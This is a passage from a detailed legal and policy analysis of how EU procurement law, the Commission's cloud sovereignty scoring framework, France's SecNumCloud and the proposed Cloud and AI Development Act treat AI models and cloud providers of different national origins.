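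**Training.** If the ministry wants to keep a reference to European training, it should at least say what it would accept as equivalent. If it is worried about copyright, it could accept a model trained elsewhere whose developer respected European authors' opt-outs. If it is worried about hidden bias, it could accept detailed records of the training data. In either case, it would do better to ask for the opt-outs or records directly than to ask for European training.

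A losing bidder can challenge a doubtful clause. The buyer must normally wait at least ten days after announcing the winner before signing the contract, and a challenge in that period usually blocks signing until a court or review body has looked at the case.

### American suppliers and the Government Procurement Agreement

The Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) is a World Trade Organization agreement whose members open listed public contracts to one another's suppliers. Its members include the EU and its member states, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Norway, Israel, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan. China, India and Turkey are not members, though China applied to join in 2007.

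Article 25 of the EU's procurement directive makes the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) binding on every ministry and city. Where the EU's commitments cover a contract, the buyer must treat goods, services and companies from other GPA members no less favourably than European ones. This protects the Swiss developers of the open model Apertus as well as OpenAI and Google. A clause that accepted only EU models would therefore create a legal problem even with Switzerland, one of the EU's closest neighbours.

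Which countries' suppliers have full access depends on who is buying and what they are buying. The EU has opened "computer and related services", a category from a United Nations classification that predates cloud computing. It opens a service to another member of the agreement only as far as that member has opened the same service to the EU. The EU's commitments to American suppliers are also narrower for local authorities than for ministries, largely because American cities remain mostly outside the agreement. An American company bidding for a national ministry's AI contract can probably claim equal treatment, but one bidding for a town hall's contract might not.

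The GPA's security exception lets a member take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests when it buys weapons, or when a purchase is "indispensable for national security". This wording leaves governments much discretion, but an assistant that answers letters about parking permits is unlikely to qualify. A second exception allows measures necessary for public order or safety, as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade. An emergency control room might rely on it. This exception lifts only the trade obligation, so the buyer must still comply with the Directive.

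### Chinese suppliers after Kolin and Qingdao

Companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have much weaker rights. The Turkish company Kolin bid unsuccessfully for a contract for a railway between two Croatian towns and challenged the award. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-652/22* (2024) that such a company cannot claim equal treatment or rely on the EU's procurement rules to contest the result. The case concerned the separate procurement directive for utilities such as railways and water companies, but the reasoning also applies to purchasing by ministries.

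The Court added that only the EU may make general rules on these companies' access. Where the EU has made no such rules, each buyer decides whether to admit the companies and, if it does, can adjust their scores.

In the Qingdao case (C-266/22), a consortium of the Chinese train maker CRRC Qingdao Sifang and a Romanian company bid to supply electric trains in Romania. During the competition, the Romanian government adopted a decree excluding bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU, and the railway authority rejected the consortium on that basis. In March 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Romania had no power to adopt such a general exclusion. A national parliament therefore can't order every city to refuse bids from Chinese AI companies, though a city can still decide to refuse one itself.

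The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *The Court of Justice decidedly jumps on the procurement protectionism bandwagon*, objects that the Kolin judgment creates legal uncertainty by stopping just short of a complete ban on bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU. The European Commission later published guidance under which buyers "may" announce in the tender documents whether they will accept these bidders. In *Bordering the irresponsible*, Sanchez-Graells calls the Commission's position on transparency extremely problematic. He has a point, because a company that spends months on a bid should know beforehand whether the buyer will open it. A careful ministry would announce its decision even if EU law doesn't require it to, since a rejected company can still sue under national law.

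The EU itself can restrict access to public contracts through the *International Procurement Instrument* (2022), a regulation aimed at countries that close their own contracts to European companies. The Commission used it after finding that China discriminated against European medical devices, and sent the member states a proposal for countermeasures on 2 June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU plans to restrict access to certain public procurement for Chinese companies*. The measure adopted later that month shuts Chinese companies out of medical device contracts above €5 million, but does not cover AI models.

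### Foreign bidders and European resellers

These rulings concern the company that bids, which may have no connection with the model's developer except a licence.

| Bidder | Right to equal treatment | May the buyer refuse it because of its country? |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Yes, where the GPA covers the contract | No, unless a security exception applies |
| Irish subsidiary of an American company | Yes, as an EU company | No, unless a security exception applies |
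| Chinese company | No | Yes, case by case |
| French reseller of a Chinese model | Yes, as an EU company | No, but it may set requirements for the model |

American cloud companies usually sign contracts with European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg. A company founded under Irish law with its seat in Ireland counts as an EU company, whoever owns it. A ministry would therefore struggle to exclude Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on grounds of nationality, even if the GPA did not cover AI services.

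Kolin helps a buyer who distrusts Chinese companies, but it does little if the concern is the model itself. If a firm in Lyon offers Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers, the bidder is French. Under the International Procurement Instrument, a service takes its origin from the company that provides it, so the service would count as French too. The buyer has to address its concerns about the model in the specification, for example by requiring security tests, training records and a system with no connection to the developer. It would have to apply the same requirements to a model from Mistral.

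The difference between American and Chinese suppliers is greatest when the developer bids directly. A ministry can reject Z.ai because it is Chinese, but it must accept a bid from a European company that runs Z.ai's GLM-5.3 if that bid meets every requirement.

### Defence and security exemptions

Articles 15 to 17 of the Directive cover purchases with defence or security aspects. Article 15 exempts a contract to the extent that a member state cannot protect its essential security interests by less intrusive means, such as confidentiality rules for bidders. The EU treaties separately allow member states to protect those interests in arms production and trade.

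The Court reads these exemptions narrowly. In 2018 it ruled against Austria, which had given the printing of passports and other official documents to one Austrian company without a competition. Austria could have protected the information by holding a tender with strict confidentiality requirements. An interior ministry that wanted to award an AI contract directly to Mistral would have to explain why such a tender would not work. A general claim that American models are a security risk would not be enough.

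A 2009 directive governs purchases of military equipment and sensitive contracts involving classified information. It lets buyers ask bidders for evidence that they can meet their obligations under export rules, and for a list of any restrictions that export controls place on using the product. In a situation like that of June 2026, a defence ministry could require an American developer to disclose whether it needs a US licence to serve foreign soldiers, and could consider that risk when scoring bids. Contracts for intelligence work fall outside both directives, so a security service can choose a European-trained model simply because it trusts the developer.

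### The Apply AI Strategy

In October 2025 the Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to spread the use of AI in industry and government. It promotes a "buy European" approach, particularly for the public sector, with a focus on open-source AI. The strategy has no legal force and cannot override the Directive or the GPA, so a ministry that cited it to exclude an American bidder would probably lose in court.

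The open-source part is easier to follow lawfully, because a buyer can ask for a licence that lets it run, study and modify the model. That would not necessarily lead it to a European model, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

### The proposed reform

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a general reform in a single regulation, COM(2026) 590, which would replace Directive 2014/24/EU and the two directives on utilities and concessions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the idea to the political guidelines of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who also promised "made in Europe" criteria in her 2025 State of the Union address.

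The proposal would set common rules for preferences that other EU laws may require in particular sectors (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026, *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'*). It would not impose a general duty to buy European. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, it would also let buyers limit a competition to certain bidders, require a minimum share of certain content, or give some bids an advantage in price or points.

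All these tools favour "EU or covered" companies and products, where "covered" means protected by the GPA or another trade agreement. If a ministry gave such bids ten extra points in a contract that the GPA covers, Mistral and OpenAI would both get them and Z.ai would not. Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026) describes the plan as clearly aimed at Chinese companies. For AI, the plan would mostly write the Kolin and Qingdao rulings into legislation and give buyers clearer instructions.

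American suppliers could lose this protection if the Commission restricts coverage. It could do so if a country fails to give European companies fair access, or if the EU needs to avoid dependencies or protect its economic security, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*. Heavy reliance on three American cloud companies might count as such a dependency. But the Commission would have to act openly against the United States, which could contest the decision at the World Trade Organization.

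Other parts of the reform could help European developers indirectly. Quality would normally have to make up at least 30% of the score, and buyers could count security and resilience as quality. In some cases buyers would have to address undue influence by other countries, which would strengthen the legal basis for a clause on continuity of service. A separate proposal for a new cybersecurity act would add grounds for excluding high-risk suppliers, according to a paper from the Austrian Ministry of Justice.

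The proposed reform will not help buyers soon. Ministers were still debating it on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Negotiations on a regulation can take up to two years, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*. Under the Commission's timeline, the new rules would apply only two years after they enter into force. A ministry that publishes a tender in 2028 will therefore almost certainly still have to follow the 2014 rules, and any part of the Cloud and AI Development Act that applies by then.

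## Scoring sovereignty in a tender under existing schemes

Public buyers can score sovereignty without new laws. The European Commission did so in a cloud tender it opened in October 2025, and France has had rules on who may host sensitive government data since 2018. Both schemes concern the cloud company much more than the developer of the model it hosts, so a buyer can follow them closely and still end up with an American or Chinese model.

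### The Commission's objectives and levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives, from ownership to energy use. The Commission assesses each bid against them.

It first gives the bid a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each objective:

- **SEAL-0:** companies or states outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
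- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and control is still exclusively foreign.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but the service depends on outsiders who control it indirectly.
- **SEAL-3:** outsiders have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** the EU has complete control, with no critical dependence on anyone outside it.

The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that falls below one of these minimums. It then calculates a Sovereignty Score for each remaining bid, which counts towards its quality marks. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published after the tender, defines a bid's overall level as the lowest it reaches on any objective.

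### Scoring an invented bid

For each objective, the buyer divides the points a bid earned by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. The score is the sum over all eight:

Sovereignty Score = Σ (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

In the example below, a Belgian company offers a ministry an assistant that runs an American open-weight model on the company's own servers. The scoring weights are the Commission's, and the bid's results are invented.

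| Objective | Examples of what counts | Weight | Share of points earned | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, EU financing, EU jobs | 15% | 80% | 12.0 |
| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Data and AI | Encryption, access records, AI models | 10% | 75% | 7.5 |
| Operational | Local staff, ease of switching | 15% | 80% | 12.0 |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% | 40% | 8.0 |
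| Technology | Open standards, open-source code | 15% | 60% | 9.0 |
| Security | Certificates, control of monitoring | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Environment | Energy use, recycling | 5% | 70% | 3.5 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **70.0** |

The score of 70 is an average that hides a weak supply chain, and averaging can hide much worse results. A bidder that earned nothing on the legal objective and full marks on everything else would score 90. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, raised this objection two weeks after the tender opened. Its *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) compared sovereignty to organic food, which cannot be 75% organic, and complained that averaging left room to "hide inconvenient truths".

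CISPE is right about the score, but the minimum levels are meant to exclude such a bid. A provider wholly exposed to foreign law should fail a SEAL-2 minimum on the legal objective, however well it scores on the others. The risk is greater for a city that copies the score without the minimums. The Commission says it gave law and security low weights partly because its tender already had strong safeguards in those areas, which another buyer's tender may lack.

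A ministry can't safely copy every factor either, because awarding points for a bidder's EU financing or its jobs in Europe could breach the rule that award criteria must concern the contract.

### What the framework covers about AI

One of the third objective's four factors is the extent to which AI models and data pipelines are "developed, trained, hosted, and governed ...". Training therefore counts, but the wording refers to who controls it, not where it happens.

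The factor also combines facts that a buyer needs to consider separately. An evaluator could reasonably give half marks to both Alibaba's Qwen on a French firm's servers and a Mistral model on an American company's cloud, even though the two products carry different risks.

The factor is also worth few points. Suppose the ministry in the example assigned it a quarter of the Data and AI points and gave the Belgian company none. Replacing the American model with a European-trained one would then add at most 2.5 points to the Sovereignty Score. A European-trained model could earn a few more points under other objectives if the ministry treats a model as software, because the Commission also considers where companies design software and create intellectual property.

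In the Commission's own tender, quality counted for 70% of the final mark and price for 30%, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services* (2026). If sovereignty made up half of the quality mark (another invented figure), those 2.5 points would add about 0.9 points to a final mark out of 100. Under a commonly used price formula, a bidder would lose the same amount by charging 3% more than the lowest bid.

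The minimum levels could have a much larger effect. The European Commission lists "EU design AI" among the main requirements for SEAL-3 on the Data and AI objective. For SEAL-2, it requires control over the data, including encryption, location and deletion, but sets no condition on who designed the model. A buyer that demanded SEAL-3 might exclude every non-EU model, which an ordinary ministry probably can't do lawfully.

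The guidance doesn't define "EU design", so it's unclear whether a Chinese model fine-tuned in Lyon would qualify. Apertus, the open Swiss model, might not qualify, because the Commission widened several references from the EU only to the European Economic Area, which excludes Switzerland.

Even a SEAL-3 grade may not cover a provider's AI models, because the Commission assesses the levels only for services that the buyer considers critical. These should include at least computing, storage, networks, security, identity management and critical platform services. A buyer of an AI assistant that wants the underlying model assessed has to add it to that list.

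### The €180 million tender

The Commission opened the competition on 10 October 2025 to companies registered in its existing purchasing system for cloud services. It wanted up to four suppliers for the EU's institutions and agencies over six years, according to *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (European Commission, 2025). The services had to be located entirely in the EU. The €180 million ceiling covers all four contracts together, or about €30 million a year.

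Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) announced the winners on 17 April:

| Lead company | Partners | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom, Luxembourg | OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, France | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT, Germany | None named | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway, France | None named | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus, Belgium | S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

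The first three groups develop their own technology. Proximus relies on S3NS, a joint venture that uses Google Cloud technology and is controlled by the French defence company Thales. Only EU companies operate the service. The Commission concluded that non-European technology can meet the minimum "when operated within a strict and appropriate framework".

The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) links the S3NS result to CISPE's earlier warnings about the scoring method and to the weight of only 10% for legal jurisdiction. But the weights affect only the score. S3NS was eligible because the Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2, and a minimum of SEAL-3 would have excluded the bid regardless of its score.

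The difference between the two levels would matter after an American order like the one that withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Commission describes a SEAL-2 service as one that keeps running if it loses access to its underlying technology, but no longer gets updates or security patches. An EU agency using Proximus could have time to move its data elsewhere, though the service would become less secure the longer the agency stayed.

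Mistral is the only European model developer the Commission names among the winners and their partners, and it belongs to the group with the most American technology. Its models may have earned the group some points for AI, but SEAL-2 did not require them. An agency that buys Mistral's models through this contract gets French models on a Google-based cloud. Scaleway also sells AI services and describes its offer as a cloud and AI platform in its announcement, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Scaleway Selected by the European Commission to Deliver a Sovereign Public Cloud* (2026).

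CISPE had predicted that most European providers would score lower than the large foreign cloud companies. European providers did better than CISPE had feared, with three of the four contracts going to groups that use their own technology. But the Commission's announcement includes no scores or losing bids, so it doesn't show whether the sovereignty criteria changed who won.

The Commission also describes the three SEAL-3 winners too generously. It calls them "immune" to supply-chain disruption from outside the EU, although its own definition of the level still allows non-EU parties marginal control. For the legal objective, its guidance describes SEAL-3 as complete insulation from non-EU legislation. However, an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, a partner in one of the winning groups, to disclose data stored on servers in France. Post Telecom, which leads that group, may have arranged the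 service so that such an order could not reach it, but a buyer should ask the company to explain how.

### SecNumCloud in France

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, created the SecNumCloud certificate in 2016. A cloud service either qualifies or does not, so a provider can't make up for American ownership with good energy management. *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, describes 360 requirements, most of them about security.

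Since 2022 the requirements have also covered ownership. The provider's head office must be in the EU. A single non-EU entity may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital and voting rights, and all non-EU entities together at most 39%. Most administration and maintenance must take place in Europe. A subsidiary of an American company therefore cannot qualify, even if all its servers are in France.

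None of these ownership rules covers where an AI model comes from. A qualified French host could run Qwen, while Mistral would have to meet the limits on foreign shareholders to get its own cloud service certified.

SecNumCloud qualification takes around 18 months and can cost a provider €1 million to €2 million. Customers pay an estimated 25% to 40% more for certified services than for the same provider's uncertified ones. Renting the four processors that Mistral's Large 4 needs costs nearly $6,900 a month at the price used earlier. With the SecNumCloud premium, that would be about $8,600 to $9,700.

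The government has narrowed its rules on when to use SecNumCloud. A 2021 circular from the prime minister required ministries to put sensitive data, including citizens' personal data, on one of the state's own clouds or a SecNumCloud service. A 2023 circular limited this requirement to data that are legally protected secrets or necessary for the state's essential tasks, and only if a breach is likely to harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property.

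The government narrowed the definition partly to reduce the risk of challenges under the Government Procurement Agreement, whose exceptions cover similar grounds. In May 2024, Article 31 of the SREN law turned much of the circular into legislation. The decree with the details was due six months later, but France did not send the Commission a draft until January 2025. The Commission and the other member states raised no objection by the April deadline.

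### What the French auditors found

Public bodies' recorded cloud orders rose from €1 million in 2020 to €52 million in 2024, according to the Cour des comptes. French suppliers received 63% of the €120 million ordered over those five years, far more than their share of the French market, and American suppliers received the rest. Nearly a third of the selected offers were for SecNumCloud hosting.

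These figures suggest that a purchasing rule can shift orders towards domestic suppliers, but they don't separate the rule's effect from a preference that French officials may have had anyway. The amounts are also small. Central government ordered €32 million of cloud services in 2024, about 1% of its annual IT spending. The digital directorate that collects the figures is not sure it has identified all the spending.

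The auditors classed seven ministries or groups of ministries as wholly or partly compliant with the policy, and three as non-compliant: agriculture, education and research, and ecological transition. For large projects, the usual breach was keeping systems in conventional data centres instead of moving them to any cloud, so a ministry could breach the policy without buying from an American provider.

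A buyer that classifies its own data can avoid a strict certificate by deciding that the data don't need one. The education ministry's staff-management system, which holds appraisals and training records, runs on the cloud of a company in an American group. The ministry accepts that the data are sensitive but says that a leak would not cause the kinds of harm listed in the law. The digital directorate took no position.

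The state's two internal clouds were meant to offer another way to comply. The finance ministry spent €55.8 million on its cloud, Nubo, between 2016 and 2024, and the interior ministry's cloud, Pi, cost a similar amount. Other ministries account for only about 5% of the clouds' use. The auditors blame discouraging prices and a limited range of services, including for AI. A ministry that wants to run a large model would therefore probably still need a commercial provider.

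The Health Data Hub, which gives researchers access to medical data, chose Microsoft as its host and had a working service within months. But the organisations that held the data distrusted the arrangement, which slowed the project down. The auditors think a less capable sovereign platform would probably have had a smoother start and wider use. Nobody can test that judgement, but the case shows that a product that is quicker to set up can still delay a buyer if its partners refuse to use it. Mondaq reports that French law requires the hub to move to a SecNumCloud host by the end of 2026.

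### Germany's criteria

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published its own criteria, C3A, in April 2026. They build on the Commission's framework, according to *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom.

Heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE and several European providers object that the German criteria allow large American cloud companies to remain as subcontractors. CISPE's members compete with those companies, but the objection is reasonable, since a subcontractor may be able to stop the service. For this reason, the Commission advises buyers in its guidance to examine the whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers.

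### Why the EU certificate lost its ownership rules

France wanted the whole EU to adopt something like SecNumCloud through the European Union Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), a planned certificate that the EU's cybersecurity agency has been discussing with member states. The first draft, from December 2020, had three security levels and no sovereignty criteria. A 2023 draft added a fourth level, "high+", with SecNumCloud's requirements on exposure to foreign laws.

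Supporters argued that a certificate for the most sensitive data should guarantee that foreign authorities can't obtain that data. Technical security alone can't guarantee this if foreign law can compel the provider to obey a court order. In October 2023 the French, German and Italian economy ministers jointly called for protection against such laws.

American trade associations had already written to their government in May 2023, calling the planned high+ level a threat to US economic interests and national security. According to the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, Germany later moved away from the French position, particularly after Amazon announced a €7.8 billion investment in a "sovereign" cloud in Brandenburg. The high+ level disappeared from the draft in spring 2024. The timing suggests that the investment influenced Germany, but the auditors offer no direct evidence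 of this, and their account comes from the country whose position was rejected.

In July 2024, France's privacy regulator asked for the planned EU cloud certificate to include immunity from foreign laws again, as an optional criterion. Talks had not resumed when the auditors finished their report in September 2025, because the EU was starting to renegotiate the law behind the certificate. Without an EU standard, French ministries still risk a court treating SecNumCloud as a barrier to companies from other member states.

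### When too few suppliers qualify

A strict requirement can leave a buyer with no choice of supplier. In July 2025, 16 services from nine companies had the SecNumCloud certificate, and most offered either basic computing and storage or finished software. Only one company, Cloud Temple, had a certified platform on which customers could build and run their own applications. A ministry that required such a platform would have had a single bidder. That bidder would win whatever it scored on the award criteria and would have little reason to keep its price down.

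Two more ambitious services, S3NS and Bleu, were then still going through certification. Bleu is a venture of Orange and Capgemini that uses Microsoft technology. Both services rely on French ownership to satisfy the rules and on American technology to match the range of the largest clouds. If such ventures qualify, buyers get more competition but remain dependent on American software.

SEAL-4, the European Commission's highest sovereignty level, requires a fully European supply chain, including chips. The Commission now admits that the level is "not today relevant" and suggests relaxing it temporarily. A more realistic top level would help buyers see which providers are more vulnerable to a hostile takeover.

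Bitkom wants to reserve high sovereignty levels for clearly defined, security-critical uses. Its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which would benefit from this limit, but the advice also suits a buyer with few qualified suppliers. A ministry could require SecNumCloud for medical files and accept a lower level for published reports. Before publishing a tender, it should count how many companies can meet each minimum level.

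A public buyer should plan time to check bidders' answers. The Commission's assessment had 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer separately for each technical layer. (The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) counts 48 criteria.) Much of the evidence came from the bidders, and the Commission found that checking their declarations took significant effort. A small town is unlikely to have the staff for this. It could ask fewer questions and require proof for each answer, starting with who trained the base model.

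## Hosting requirements in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require public bodies throughout the EU to use cloud services that meet one of four common sovereignty standards, called Union assurance levels. Articles 29 and 30 determine which level a public body needs, and Annex II lists the criteria for each. The criteria apply to the cloud service, its provider and the provider's subcontractors. They do not cover where a model was trained, so a hospital could meet a strict level with a Chinese model and fail to meet it with a French one, depending on whose cloud it uses.

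### The risk assessment

Under Article 29 of the European Commission's proposal, each member state would carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act entering into force, and then every two years or whenever necessary. It would list the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". The list would cover defence, justice, policing and border control, and the sectors under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which include energy, transport and health. The member state would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4. EU institutions would assess their own activities in the same way.

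The government would have to consider how sensitive the data are, what harm unlawful foreign access could do, and what would happen if the service stopped. An AI tool that summarises police interviews would probably get a high level because its data are sensitive. One that helps direct ambulances might get a high level because an interruption could do harm, even if the tool stores few personal details.

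The Commission would write the method and templates. Governments would report their results within three months and say where they had departed from the method. If the Commission considered a level inappropriate, it could set a different one, so a health ministry that assigned hospital records to level 2 might later have to move them to level 3.

Activities that a government leaves off its list need only level 1. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) puts these at about 70% of public sector activities.

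### The criteria for each level

The table summarises the main criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A service must meet the criteria of every lower level to reach a higher one.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider based in the EU | Yes | Yes, with its subcontractors | Yes, with its subcontractors | Yes, with its subcontractors |
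| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with proven safeguards | Forbidden, unless the Commission recognises the country | Forbidden |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | Sensitive data always in the EU |
| Staff | No general rule | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
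| Technical support from outside the EU | Allowed with safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software from foreign companies | No general check | Allowed after checks | Allowed after checks | No foreign control over its development |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None required | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

The large American cloud companies should reach level 1 fairly easily, since they already have European subsidiaries and data centres. Chinese cloud companies would probably fail it, because a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not make it report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021. Alibaba's cloud could fail level 1 while a French cloud that runs Alibaba's Qwen model meets it, because this criterion applies only to the provider.

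At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner can't restrict, interrupt or degrade the service, or obtain customer data. It must also show that its owner can't make it enforce foreign sanctions, embargoes or similar measures. Amazon removed Anthropic's models from its cloud on a US order in June 2026. An auditor who counted AI models as part of the service would have to ask how Amazon could avoid removing them on another such order.

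Level 3 rules out foreign control. To check this, the auditor would trace shareholders up to the ultimate owners and look at vetoes, board seats and commercial or financial ties. If Mistral wanted level 3 for the cloud service it runs itself, it would have to disclose the rights of its American investors.

Article 18 allows an exception to the level 3 ban for providers from countries that the Commission recognises as "associated third countries". To qualify, a country must have an open cloud market, give European providers equivalent access to its public contracts and have an EU decision that its data protection is adequate. It must also have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order is strong evidence that the United States would fail the last two conditions. The EU's data protection decision for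 the United States covers only American companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework.

The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which look like more plausible candidates. Even they might struggle to meet a condition that a country must be unable to force providers to enforce sanctions, though the Commission would disregard sanctions that EU or national law accepts.

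The criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so even a level 4 service may use Nvidia's processors. SEAL-4, the top grade in the Commission's own purchasing framework, requires European chips, which makes it harder to reach than level 4.

### How a provider proves its level

For level 1, a provider assesses itself and publishes a statement. A small or medium-sized company's statement is immediately valid throughout the EU, while a larger company needs recognition from a national authority. For levels 2 to 4, the provider pays for an independent audit, which an auditor must review every year.

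The national authority then has 60 days to examine the evidence, and authorities in other member states have another 60 days to object. If they can't agree, the Commission can decide. Only the authority in the country of the provider's main establishment may grant recognition. For the European subsidiaries of American cloud companies, that would often be Ireland or Luxembourg, where these companies are large employers. The right to object gives other governments some protection against a lenient authority.

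### Deadlines and exceptions

A public body that has to change its cloud service after a risk assessment would get at most 12 months. If the Act entered into force on 1 January 2028, it would apply from 1 January 2029, which would also be the deadline for the first risk assessments and for naming the national authorities. An authority named on that day could take until about May to recognise its first service, even if the audit was already complete. A hospital required to switch by the end of 2029 would then have about eight months to hold a tender and move its data.

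Audits could make the schedule even tighter. SecNumCloud qualification in France takes about 18 months. If level 3 audits took as long, and providers waited for the Act to apply before starting them, few recognised services would exist when the first buyers needed them.

Article 30 lets a buyer depart from the levels in three exceptional cases. The first is that no recognised service can meet the need and no reasonable alternative exists, provided the buyer hasn't written the tender narrowly to produce that result. The second is that a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids or bidders. The third is that compliance would impose a "disproportionate cost".

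These exceptions could have larger effects than the Commission probably intends. Their wording releases the buyer from all four levels, so a hospital that can't afford level 3 would not clearly have to buy level 2. The main rule is also loosely worded. Article 30(3) requires level "2, 3 or 4" for activities on the government's list, but does not explicitly require the level the government chose. A recital refers to the "appropriate" level, and a court would probably read the article as requiring the chosen level.

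The Commission gives no figure for a disproportionate cost. By contrast, the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, a separate bill to support European manufacturing, would let buyers presume that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. Ministers were still debating that bill on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

If level 3 cloud services carried the same premium as SecNumCloud services, an estimated 25% to 40%, most buyers could use a 25% presumption to avoid them. Without a figure, buyers have to defend their own judgement, and cautious ones may pay the premium to avoid a court case. European providers therefore have reason to prefer wording without a figure, at least until a court interprets it. The Commission also doesn't explain whether the comparison includes the cost of moving data and retraining staff, which could exceed the price difference in the first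 year.

### Whether remote access to a model is a cloud service

The proposal takes its definition of a cloud service from NIS2, which describes a digital service that gives on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A ministry that rents processors and runs a model on them is clearly buying a cloud service. It is less clear whether a ministry that sends questions to Claude or GPT-6 through an API is also buying one.

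There is a good case that remote access to a model counts as a cloud service, because the supplier's processors serve many customers and capacity grows with demand. The European Parliament's briefing cites a classification by the cybersecurity agency ENISA that counts finished applications such as office software as cloud services, alongside infrastructure and development platforms. An AI assistant that a ministry uses through a browser resembles office software more than anything outside those categories.

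The opposing argument is that someone who sends a prompt administers no computing resources. Articles 32, 33 and 37 of the proposal also refer to "cloud computing services" and "AI systems" separately, while Article 30 mentions only cloud services. A supplier could argue that the Commission left AI systems out of Article 30 on purpose. But the separate term is also useful for covering AI systems that run on a buyer's own computers without any cloud.

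Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes a launch statement that describes the four levels as a framework for providers of "cloud and artificial intelligence services". This supports the broad reading, which is probably the better one. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by adding a sentence to Article 2.

If remote access counts, its supplier needs at least level 1. OpenAI would have to serve public bodies through a European company from data centres in the EU. Mistral might have to end the limited data transfers abroad that its regional service allows, because under level 1, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise.

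If remote access doesn't count, a ministry would need a recognised provider for its email but could send the same text to a model hosted in California without one. Other laws, including the GDPR, would still apply.

### Whether model weights are software

From level 2, providers must check the software they use and list its components for the auditor. For components from foreign companies, they must block remote features that could disrupt the service, have security-relevant source code audited, and keep a plan for switching if the vendor fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. They must also guard against remote tampering through open-source software.

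Whether these checks cover a model's weights depends on another borrowed definition, that of software. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines it as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. The program that runs a model is code, but the weights are only numbers, so a narrow reading excludes them. Article 32 supports this reading because it lists "software" and "models" separately. The purpose of the checks supports a broader reading, since a developer can hide harmful behaviour in weights as well as in code.

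Counting weights as software would add less protection than it seems to. A downloaded file has no connection to its developer, so the provider has no remote feature to block. A source-code audit can't reveal a hidden trigger in the weights. The most useful requirement would be the switching plan, which could name another model that the provider has already tested. If weights don't count as software, even this requirement wouldn't apply to a foreign model.

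Under the broad reading, a European model would have a small advantage at levels 2 and 3. The checks on foreign components would not apply to weights from Mistral, which is based in the EU. The advantage would be larger at level 4, where the provider must show that no foreign company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software.

A European host could argue that it controls its own copy of Qwen because it can fine-tune the copy and fix its faults. An auditor could reply that Alibaba designed the model and decides whether to develop a successor. A model's origin could matter more here than anywhere else in Annex II, but that depends on two unsettled questions of interpretation.

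The rules on subcontractors could favour a Chinese model over a French one. A subcontractor is a company that contributes to the service under a direct contract with the provider. A provider can offer Qwen 3 32B without a contract with Alibaba, but it needs an agreement with Mistral to offer Large 4. If that agreement made Mistral a subcontractor, a level 3 audit would have to cover Mistral's ownership and staff as well. A simple licence may not make Mistral a subcontractor, but continuing technical help probably would.

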